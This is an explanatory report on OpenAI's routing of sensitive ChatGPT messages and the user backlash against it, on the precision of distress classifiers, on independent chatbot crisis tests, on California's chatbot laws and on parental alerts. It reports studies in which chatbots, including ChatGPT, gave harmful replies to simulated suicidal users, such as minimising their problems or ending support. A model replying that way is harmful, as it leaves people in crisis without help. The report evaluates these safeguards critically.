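By his account, the staff acknowledged that the safety systems flagged too many harmless messages, and said that OpenAI preferred a false alarm to a missed case. The routers would stay, but users should expect fewer mistakes as the systems became more precise. The staff also regarded GPT-4o in its old form as too psychologically risky to keep. Their answer was more direct than Altman's.

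The people in that thread were not typical of ChatGPT's users. The Decoder points out that r/OpenAI attracts enthusiasts with technical knowledge, while most people never look at the list of models. Complaints are also more likely to reach a forum than good experiences are. Someone who felt calmer after a rerouted reply would have had little reason to post about it, and might not have known that a different model had answered. But the thread also leaves out unhappy customers who cancelled without posting. It is useful for learning what kinds of message caused trouble and why people minded, but it can't show how many people were affected or whether routing did more good than harm.

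### Lai's study of the August protest

The best research on users' reactions concerns an earlier event, the August 2025 protest over the first removal of GPT-4o. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai (2026) collected English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. After removing duplicates, Lai had 1,482 posts from 381 accounts.

Two researchers read all the posts and noted which of ten themes each one contained. About 13 per cent described a practical dependence on GPT-4o, for example in a creative business. About 27 per cent described an emotional attachment, often in the language of friendship or bereavement, and about 6 per cent described both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the ten themes.

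Lai also examined why private disappointment had turned into a public campaign. Lai used lists of words and phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, and separately to check whether it used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7 per cent used rights language, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. Posts that mentioned lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment.

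The difference came largely from the angriest posts. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6 per cent also used rights language. The figure was 14.6 per cent for posts that plainly said the user had lost a choice, about the same as for posts that scored 0 or 1. Lai suggests that people defend their freedom more vigorously when a restriction feels like an order from someone else, a response psychologists call reactance.

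That last group contained only 31 posts, 16 of which used rights language, so Lai calls the result suggestive. The accounts in the study averaged almost four posts each, so a few persistent campaigners could have shifted the figure. People who already saw the matter as one of rights may also have been more likely to choose a word like "forced". Lai reports the figures as associations but goes further in the conclusion, calling the removal of choice a key catalyst for the protest.

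The #keep4o movement's press release cites Lai's study as evidence that losing GPT-4o causes "neurological" bereavement, although Lai studied social media posts and took no neurological measurements. The release also attributes a remark about a new model "wearing the skin of my dead friend" to a participant, but the study had no such participants, and Lai took the remark from a news report.

Lai's findings apply to safety routing only indirectly. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu, a change visible to anyone who had used it. In September, GPT-4o remained on the menu, but ChatGPT overrode that choice for particular messages. If people reacted to both changes in the same way, a notice in the chat would have addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the feeling of coercion. Lai cites earlier research in which people adapted more easily to changes they could opt into. That favours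 an opt-in setting over a notice, though nobody appears to have tested either with ChatGPT's router.

### What OpenAI changed, and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI responded most fully to complaints about tone. GPT-5.1 came with new style presets, and from 19 December 2025 users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, according to OpenAI's release notes. In March 2026 the company updated its fast model to give fewer unnecessary caveats. These changes made the current models more pleasant for some people who had preferred GPT-4o, but they did not affect when ChatGPT switched models.

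OpenAI conceded very little on the switching itself. Users had been asking since September for an opt-out and a way to lock their chosen model, and they got neither. The adult mode that might have relaxed the rules was also late. In October Altman said the goal was to release it in December. Zvi reported that by mid-November OpenAI no longer had a firm plan for it, and at the end of January the company said it was still working towards an adult version.

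On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The #keep4o movement objected that this percentage was calculated from some 800 million people, most of whom used the free service and could not select GPT-4o. The criticism is fair, because a share of paying subscribers would have been more informative and OpenAI did not give one. If OpenAI did calculate it from 800 million people, about 800,000 were still choosing GPT-4o, more than 200 times the number who signed the larger petition.

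The movement also alleges that OpenAI used the router to push people away from GPT-4o and so justify removing it. Routing may well have made the model less attractive, but the movement offers no evidence that OpenAI intended this. OpenAI's figure refers to people who chose GPT-4o, so it would presumably still have included those whose messages were routed to another model.

In January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any such retirement after the backlash of August 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). In the October livestream, he said there were "no plans to sunset 4o" but would not promise to keep it forever. Plans can change in three months, so the January announcement does not contradict that statement. It is much harder to reconcile with the promise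 of plenty of notice, especially since OpenAI had kept the original GPT-5 models available to subscribers for three months after GPT-5.1 replaced them.

The movement demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o, release it for anyone to run, and apologise for the silent rerouting. It threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on 13 February. OpenAI retired the model that day as planned. Businesses and universities could use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Ordinary subscribers kept their old conversations, but could continue them only with newer models.

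## How well distress detection works and who measures it

OpenAI's staff promised more precise safety systems. These would reduce false alarms but could not eliminate them, because people in acute distress are such a small share of ChatGPT's users that even an accurate system flags many users who are not.

How many depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of real cases among everyone the classifier checks. *Recall* is the share of those real cases that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real. A smoke alarm that goes off for every fire and every slice of burnt toast has perfect recall but poor precision, because burnt toast causes most of its alarms.

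### How common acute distress is on ChatGPT

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

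These small shares represent many people because ChatGPT has so many users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the total at more than 800 million a week, and the Australian Psychological Society reported that 1.2 million users showed indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million users would have shown these indicators.

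OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and it did not publish a margin of error. Small errors matter when the events are so rare. If OpenAI's system had wrongly counted 0.05 per cent of all users as suicidal, a third of the 1.2 million would be false positives. The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only explicit indicators and some people only hint at suicidal thoughts.

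### An illustrative calculation

OpenAI does not appear to have published the recall or false-positive rate of the classifier behind its router, so the error rates in this example are invented. Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week and that 1.2 million of them, or 0.15 per cent, are at risk of suicide. A classifier with 90 per cent recall finds 1.08 million of them and misses 120,000. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 798.8 million users, it raises about 8 million false alarms, and only about 12 per cent of the people it flags are at risk.

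| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Real cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | about 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.08 million | 0.80 million | about 57% |
| 0.01% | 1.08 million | 0.08 million | about 93% |

For a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With the base rate and recall in this example, half of the flags are correct only if the classifier wrongly flags no more than about 0.135 per cent of unaffected users, which is roughly the base rate itself. A classifier that correctly clears 99 per cent of unaffected users still wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, more than seven times that limit.

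ChatGPT's router checks individual messages, and the base rate for messages is even lower. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the classifiers in the first two rows of the table had the same error rates on messages, their precision would be about 4 per cent and 31 per cent.

Errors on single messages also add up for each user. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless messages at random, someone who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary switch. Real errors are unlikely to be random, so someone who writes about a bereavement might trigger the classifier often, while a programmer might never trigger it.

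A classifier with low precision can still be useful. At 12 per cent precision, a flagged user is about 80 times more likely to be at risk than a user picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. A more careful reply does fairly little harm to a user flagged by mistake, but if the company called the emergency services for every flagged user, about seven out of eight calls would be for someone who was not at risk.

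In a footnote about tolerating false positives, OpenAI compared distress detection to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The comparison is sound, but OpenAI did not say how many false positives it had accepted.

### How OpenAI tested the October model

Along with these estimates, OpenAI published an evaluation of the 3 October update to GPT-5, which had just begun to receive most of the sensitive messages. Clinicians compared its replies with those of GPT-4o. OpenAI also used automated tests to compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5, and estimated how much undesired replies had fallen in real conversations since then.

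| Subject of the conversation | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% (n=677) | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (n=630) | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% (n=507) | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

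The clinicians' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o is the most relevant to routing, because the subscribers who objected most had chosen GPT-4o and received GPT-5 instead. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 in all three areas. But OpenAI gave only relative reductions, so a fall of 52 per cent could mean from 40 undesired replies in every 100 to about 19, or from 10 to about 5. OpenAI also did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

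When the clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI called fair. That is clearly better than the 50 per cent expected if two people each approved half the replies at random. But they still disagreed about roughly one reply in four, which limits how precisely anyone can measure whether an answer to a person in distress is good.

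The automated scores rose the most, but they are harder to interpret. For the tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded whether each reply avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but in different conversations, would also score better. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's figures how much of the improvement came from this effect.

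The October model improved most on two tests that OpenAI introduced with it, one for emotional reliance and one for delusions, psychosis and mania. On older tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent for users who expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent for requests for self-harm instructions. The update also lowered the model's accuracy on a quiz of short factual questions from 46 to 44 per cent.

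OpenAI's headline claim that undesired responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent is based on its estimates for live use. These are more realistic than tests on unusually hard cases, but OpenAI again did not give the starting rates. It attributed the fall in undesired responses about self-harm and suicide to both the improved model and "additional safeguards". Routing may have contributed to that fall, but the figure doesn't show how much.

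In all these results, the clinicians and the automated graders judged how a model replied in sensitive conversations. They did not test whether the router could tell those conversations apart from a sad short story or a complaint about work. The clinicians' scores would be the same even if the router sent half of all harmless messages to the October model.

OpenAI could measure the router's precision by asking clinicians to read a sample of rerouted messages and count those that showed real distress. Recall is harder to measure because missed cases are scattered among billions of ordinary messages. OpenAI estimates that about 50 in every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It could make the search easier by focusing on messages that scored just below the rerouting threshold.

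OpenAI does not appear to have published either measurement. The public evidence about the router's mistakes is still mainly user reports and small collections such as Lex's 48 exchanges, which can't be used to calculate an error rate.

OpenAI continued to measure replies after October. In its documentation for GPT-5.1, released that November, OpenAI said it had added emotional reliance and mental health to its pre-release safety tests. It also reported early measurements from live use, and described the pre-release tests as close to a "worst case". The pre-release tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. They can show whether a new model is worse than its predecessor, which matters because OpenAI replaces its default model every few months.

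### Safety summaries

The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 are meant to catch cases that a classifier reading only one conversation would miss. OpenAI tested them, together with related training, in simulated high-risk conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. Within one long conversation, where the model already has the earlier messages, they improved by 50 per cent and 16 per cent respectively. OpenAI did not report the before and after scores, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remained.

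OpenAI also assessed the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations. For example, if ChatGPT recorded a novelist's plot as her own plan, it might respond warily to her next question about medicines without her knowing why.

To check for side effects, OpenAI compared ordinary chats with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about the quality of everyday replies, but it does not measure how many people have a summary that should not have been written. There could be many such summaries without a visible effect on an average taken over ordinary chats.

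The summaries also create a privacy risk that message-by-message routing does not, because they keep a record of what may be the worst moment of someone's life, while the router can judge a message and do nothing further. OpenAI keeps the notes separate from ChatGPT's general memory, and it consulted mental health experts on how long the model should take earlier events into account. But it did not say in its announcement how long that is, or whether users can read, correct or delete a note.

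### What independent tests have found

The closest independent test of a crisis trigger at OpenAI involved ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical questions launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 14 short descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). A banner offering a crisis line appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

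The banner was also less reliable for patients who seemed at greater risk. It appeared for only one of six descriptions in which the patient had thought of a specific method, and more reliably for a patient who had not. For one 27-year-old with a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 versions that listed only symptoms, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results, which did not make the patient any safer.

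ChatGPT Health advised this patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers counted as an acceptable answer. The model seems to have treated the case as urgent even though the banner didn't appear, which suggests that a separate, cruder check controlled the banner. The study shows that an OpenAI safeguard could fail because of irrelevant details, months after the company had reported large improvements in its models' replies. It can't establish how the router behaves, because the researchers tested a different feature and asked it to choose between four levels of urgency.

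Researchers who tested ordinary ChatGPT later that year found that it rarely missed an obvious crisis. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI used a language model to play six people in suicidal crisis. They held 120 conversations of 20 turns with each chatbot through its public interface. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, recognised the risk in 59 of 60 conversations about suicidal thoughts and in all 60 about a suicide plan.

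Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. In 48.3 per cent of GPT-5.5's conversations, the study counted at least one instance of harmful content, such as minimising the problem or taking the place of professional care. In 16.7 per cent, it counted five or more. GPT-5.5 was still one of the two safest systems tested. xAI's Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85 per cent of conversations but produced five or more instances of harmful content in 82.5 per cent.

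Liao and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, grade all the conversations, and they acknowledge that a single judge may favour some companies' products. Every simulated user was in crisis, so the study could not measure false alarms, and a chatbot that treated everyone as suicidal would have achieved perfect recognition.

Less obvious distress appears to be harder for chatbots to handle. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested GPT-5 and three other models on 2,160 simulated crises, including depression, anorexia and psychosis. GPT-5 did best, and graders judged that 91.9 per cent of its replies about suicide improved the situation. Across all types of crisis, however, its figure was lowest at the earliest stage, when the signs were mildest and a classifier would have the least evidence. It was 76.4 per cent at that stage and 93.0 per cent at the fourth.

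Other studies have tested how chatbots respond after detecting a crisis. In the 2026 study *Large language models for late-life depression*, only 12 of 30 ChatGPT replies to a crisis contained everything the researchers required, though Gemini and Doubao did worse. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a test by Santos and colleagues in which six chatbots, including ChatGPT, showed many of the behaviours that clinicians recommend, but few consistently kept the conversation open. A chatbot can pass a simple safety test by giving a helpline number, even if it then ends the conversation and leaves the person without support.

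The late-life depression study is unusual because it counted errors in both directions. Of ChatGPT's 90 replies, 9 recommended care that was not urgent enough and 7 recommended care that was too urgent. All the scenarios were about depression, so the 7 overly urgent replies do not show how often ChatGPT would mistake an ordinary bad day for a crisis.

Results for one model also may not hold for the next. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 12 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and suicide, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 29 per cent for GPT-5.2. The test may not have reproduced all of ChatGPT's safeguards, so these are not failure rates for the product. They do suggest that OpenAI's evidence about the October model is of little use for judging its successors unless someone repeats the tests.

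The same study reported a false-negative rate of 0.38 per cent for Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, based on an audit of 20,000 real conversations. No such error rate is available for ChatGPT's router. The audit may not have found every miss, so Ash's true rate may be higher. OpenAI's task is also harder because ChatGPT's users are far more varied than Ash's, but the study shows that a company's real conversations can yield a publishable estimate.

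Researchers have few shared tools for measuring how well chatbots detect distress. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7 per cent of the queries in the health tests it examined. Of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts, only nine came from tests that use conversations. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of existing studies, found no agreed standard for how a chatbot should identify a crisis. Each company can therefore choose its own definition of distress and measure of success.

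### What California requires companies to do and report

California has begun to regulate chatbots' crisis responses with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October and which took effect the following January. The law covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. It names no products, but its definition is broad enough that it could apply to ChatGPT.

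Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a suicide hotline, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. The law does not require a company to switch models or set a minimum recall or precision.

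From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must post data from them online. Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law does not define.

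Referral counts will be hard to interpret. In the illustrative calculation, two classifiers each correctly identified 1.08 million people at risk, but one flagged about 9.1 million users and the other 1.9 million. If each flagged user received one referral, a company using the less precise classifier would report almost five times as many referrals. Readers of the official data could mistake the higher count for a sign that its users have more serious problems or that the company is more diligent.

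An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Companies would also have had to undergo regular outside audits and publish a summary, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers removed these requirements before the bill passed.

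SB 243 also gives companies a legal reason to set a low threshold for referrals and accept more false positives. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company that fails to refer a suicidal user may face such a claim, but an unnecessary referral does not violate the law.

California amended SB 243 on 10 September 2026 through SB 1119, whose main part is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the amendment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The amendment replaced the rules for known minors with a much longer set of protections for children. It kept the suicide protocol and the annual report, which apply to users of all ages.

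Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children may use, a company must assess the risks to them and document how it tested for each type of harm. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also requires the company to cite the public tests it consulted and describe any of its own. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent where that is safe or give the child direct access to a crisis line.

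Adam's Law also brings back outside audits, but only for child safety, so the law still requires no outside check on how well a chatbot detects distress in adults. Large companies must have a first audit done by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and another every two years. The auditor must document how the company tested whether its protections work, which could include a classifier's error rates. The public will see only a high-level summary. The state's attorney general can obtain the full report but must keep it confidential.

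## ChatGPT's parental controls and alerts to parents

The parental alerts that Adam's Law will require depend on a link between a child's account and a parent's. ChatGPT has offered this link since 29 September 2025, two days after users discovered safety routing. It lets a parent restrict what a teenager does in ChatGPT, and it lets OpenAI warn the parent about a conversation the teenager may have wanted to keep private. OpenAI can't take back a mistaken alert once a parent has read it, whereas a user whose message is misrouted gets an unexpected reply and can carry on.

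### Linking the accounts

OpenAI made the controls available to every ChatGPT user on launch day, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent with a ChatGPT account sends the teenager an invitation, and the accounts link only if the teenager accepts. Teenagers can also invite a parent. Each teenager can link with only one parent at a time, so if the parents live apart, one of them has no access to the settings or the alerts.

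Linking the accounts automatically turns on extra protections that reduce graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can turn these protections off. The parent can also choose to set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and to turn off voice mode, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's conversations to train OpenAI's models. Parents cannot read the conversations.

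OpenAI has since added more switches, including one for connecting health data, and most features stay on unless a parent turns them off. OpenAI's materials differ on whether model training is on by default. A picture in the launch post showed it switched on. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the default as off, but by late November *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as on. OpenAI may have changed the setting or corrected a mistake. Either way, a parent who last checked in August could wrongly believe the default is off.

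If the teenager does not accept the invitation, the parent sees only that it is pending and can resend it. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI applied the extra content protections only to teenagers with linked accounts. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used age prediction to protect some teenagers without a parent's involvement, but parents still need a linked account to receive alerts.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out at launch that this ends adult oversight. Unlinking lets a teenager with a controlling parent escape that oversight, but it also lets a teenager in danger remove the alerts before anyone needs them, in which case the notice about unlinking may be the only warning the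 parent gets.

### From a message to an alert

If a 15-year-old with a linked account writes that she wants to hurt herself, an automated system flags the message and a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts her parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, says in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review everything the system flags before a parent is notified.

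Because of the review, an employee sees a classifier's false positive before a parent does. Safety routing has no such check, and could hardly have one, because the chatbot has to reply within seconds. Human review also delays the alert and means that a stranger reads what the teenager wrote.

The parent receives a brief description of the concern, but no part of the conversation. At launch, according to Bitdefender, OpenAI told parents in the alert that their child might have mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and suggested ways to talk about it. Parents could also ask OpenAI for details such as when the conversations took place or whether their child had explored a particular method of self-harm, according to Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls*. Jonas told Platformer that OpenAI wanted to give parents enough information to act on while preserving some of the teenager's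 privacy.

Bitdefender reported in 2025 that OpenAI would try to reach parents within a few hours. By August 2026, OpenAI was aiming to reach them within an hour of the teenager's message. OpenAI warns parents on its help page that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not catch every concern.

OpenAI has been less clear about when it would call the emergency services itself. In mid-September 2025 it mentioned involving law enforcement "in rare cases of acute distress", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. When it launched the alerts two weeks later, it was still working out the process, and gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent. On its help page as of late November 2026, OpenAI tells families to call the emergency services themselves and does not say when it would do so, so a parent who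 misses an alert can't know whether anyone else will act on it.

OpenAI has gradually widened the alerts. On 13 July 2026 it began alerting parents when it bans their teenager's account over violent activity. Fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger should not trigger this alert, according to an update to OpenAI's launch post that also appears in the Chinese edition, *家長控制簡介* (2025). OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in September. By late November it was introducing alerts for when it ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over serious concerns about violence. Adults can use a separate, voluntary feature, Trusted Contact, to choose someone for OpenAI to notify if it identifies a serious concern about suicide.

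### Late alerts, false alarms and unsafe homes

The most acute suicidal crises typically resolve within 24 to 48 hours, according to an experts' letter quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. An alert that reaches a parent two days later may therefore come after the worst danger has passed, or too late to help.

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent. That is hard to dispute when the alternative is missing a suicide risk, but false alarms can also do harm. A teenager whose parents confront her about a short story that triggered an alert may stop writing honestly to ChatGPT, and perhaps to anyone else, while parents who receive several false alarms may ignore a real one. Reviewers can prevent some of these mistakes if they have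 time to read the conversation properly, but they have less time as OpenAI promises faster alerts.

Some teenagers are also in distress because of their parents. Platformer gives the example of a queer teenager whose thoughts of self-harm come partly from an unsupportive family. Leaving her exact words out of the alert protects her to some extent, but even a short alert can lead her parents to ask questions she does not feel safe answering. She can refuse to link her account to a parent's, but a controlling parent may insist.

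Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that some parents contribute to a teenager's eating disorder, but she still supported the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on the family. That is a reason to alert parents in general, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to alert a particular teenager's parents. Adam's Law will require an alert only where it is safe, and OpenAI does not appear to have explained how its reviewers would judge that from a conversation.

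Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, argued that OpenAI should have tried such alerts on a smaller group first, to test whether they were accurate and whether they led to better outcomes for teenagers. Of all the features in ChatGPT's parental controls, alerts have the strongest case for a staged rollout, because even a correct alert can do harm. OpenAI made the original alerts available to all users at once and does not appear to have published evidence about what happened to families afterwards.

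### Tests in the autumn of 2025

In OpenAI's launch post, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families, called the controls a good starting point. Less than a month later, on 23 October, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It credited OpenAI with better crisis detection, but found that alerts about suicide and self-harm frequently arrived more than 24 hours late.

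A further test in November produced similar results. Torney told Engadget that alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive after testers explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm, and that some never came. Neither Common Sense Media's October press release nor Torney's account of the November test gives the number of accounts or alerts, so the tests show that delays occurred but not how typical they were.

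That month the Family Online Safety Institute published its own evaluation, Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, based on a simulated teenager's account. It identified problems with age checks, delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and purchases in the chat. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes the evaluation's verdict that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* rightly adds that the test is not evidence of how the later product performs. Delayed enforcement may have persisted, since OpenAI still warns that some changes to the settings affect only new conversations.

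Movieguide reported second-hand that ChatGPT sometimes created images after a parent had turned image generation off, and that some alerts arrived up to 24 hours late. This would be weak evidence on its own, but the delays match Common Sense Media's findings.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI revised the whole arrangement by introducing ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom age prediction estimates to be under 18, is moved to this version automatically. It uses the same app and models, with different settings, instructions and classifiers. OpenAI offered it on free and paid personal plans, with the full Australian rollout due on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

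In 2025 a family had to link accounts before the extra content protections applied. Those protections now apply by default to every user OpenAI identifies as a teenager. Golin and other critics had long argued for this, because most parents never use optional controls. A family still has to link accounts before a parent can set quiet hours or receive alerts.

OpenAI also placed new limits on how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. The chatbot is supposed to avoid romantic language and anything that fosters emotional dependence, and it may not suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. Jonas said it should not call itself a friend either (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). These limits address the human-like manner that Adam Raine's parents blame in their lawsuit.

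Many of the other changes concern schoolwork. Study mode guides students through a problem with hints and questions, and OpenAI now suggests it when a teenager seems to want homework done for them. Teenagers or linked parents can also set study hours, during which new chats start in Study mode.

The announcement included new alerts about eating disorders, but OpenAI did not switch them on until 10 September. Some features took more than four weeks to arrive, and OpenAI did not tell parents when each one started working. For about three weeks, a parent who had read the announcement could reasonably have taken the lack of an eating disorder alert as a good sign, even though those alerts were not yet working.

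### The October 2026 test of the alerts

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute finished one round of tests on ChatGPT's teenage accounts the day before the launch. It repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts across the two rounds, about half in each. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe.

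The Institute says in its summary, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), that its funders include makers of some of the products it tests, and that it keeps full editorial independence. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the OpenAI Foundation is one of these funders, and KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that Common Sense Media also receives funding from OpenAI. That money would be more likely to soften a verdict on ChatGPT than to harden it. But Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's safety, and its ratings reflect its own view of how much risk is acceptable, so the counts behind the rating are more useful than the rating itself.

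To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account. They posed as four invented teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

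OpenAI replied that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before it can send alerts, and that most of this testing may have ended before then. It also told Engadget that a technical problem might have delayed some messages. The Institute checked its records and found that some of its accounts had been linked for three hours and others had not. It stood by its findings but did not say how many accounts were in each group. Only the accounts that had been linked long enough are evidence that OpenAI failed to detect a crisis, and it is hard to judge how serious the failure was without knowing how many there were.

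The waiting period is itself a weakness. A parent may link accounts because something frightened them that evening, and they would get no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI's help page did not mention the wait at the start of August. The company added a mention of it after reviewing the Institute's draft.

The second round of tests began 16 days before eating-disorder alerts started on 10 September, so any eating-disorder conversations before that date could not have produced an alert. Yet Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the Institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the new features were fully launched.

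The Institute did receive four alerts during its longer tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. They received one alert three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another such account and received two alerts within an hour of testing the subject. That is much faster than the delays of 2025 and meets OpenAI's target, though two alerts are very few to judge by.

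Psychiatrists had judged that more than half of the prompts in these tests called for a crisis resource. Some of these prompts may not have warranted an alert, because a teenager can need a helpline number when there is no good reason to contact a parent. Still, OpenAI sent no further alerts as the conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders continued. The alerts also did not give the time of the conversation, so parents could not tell whether the danger was current.

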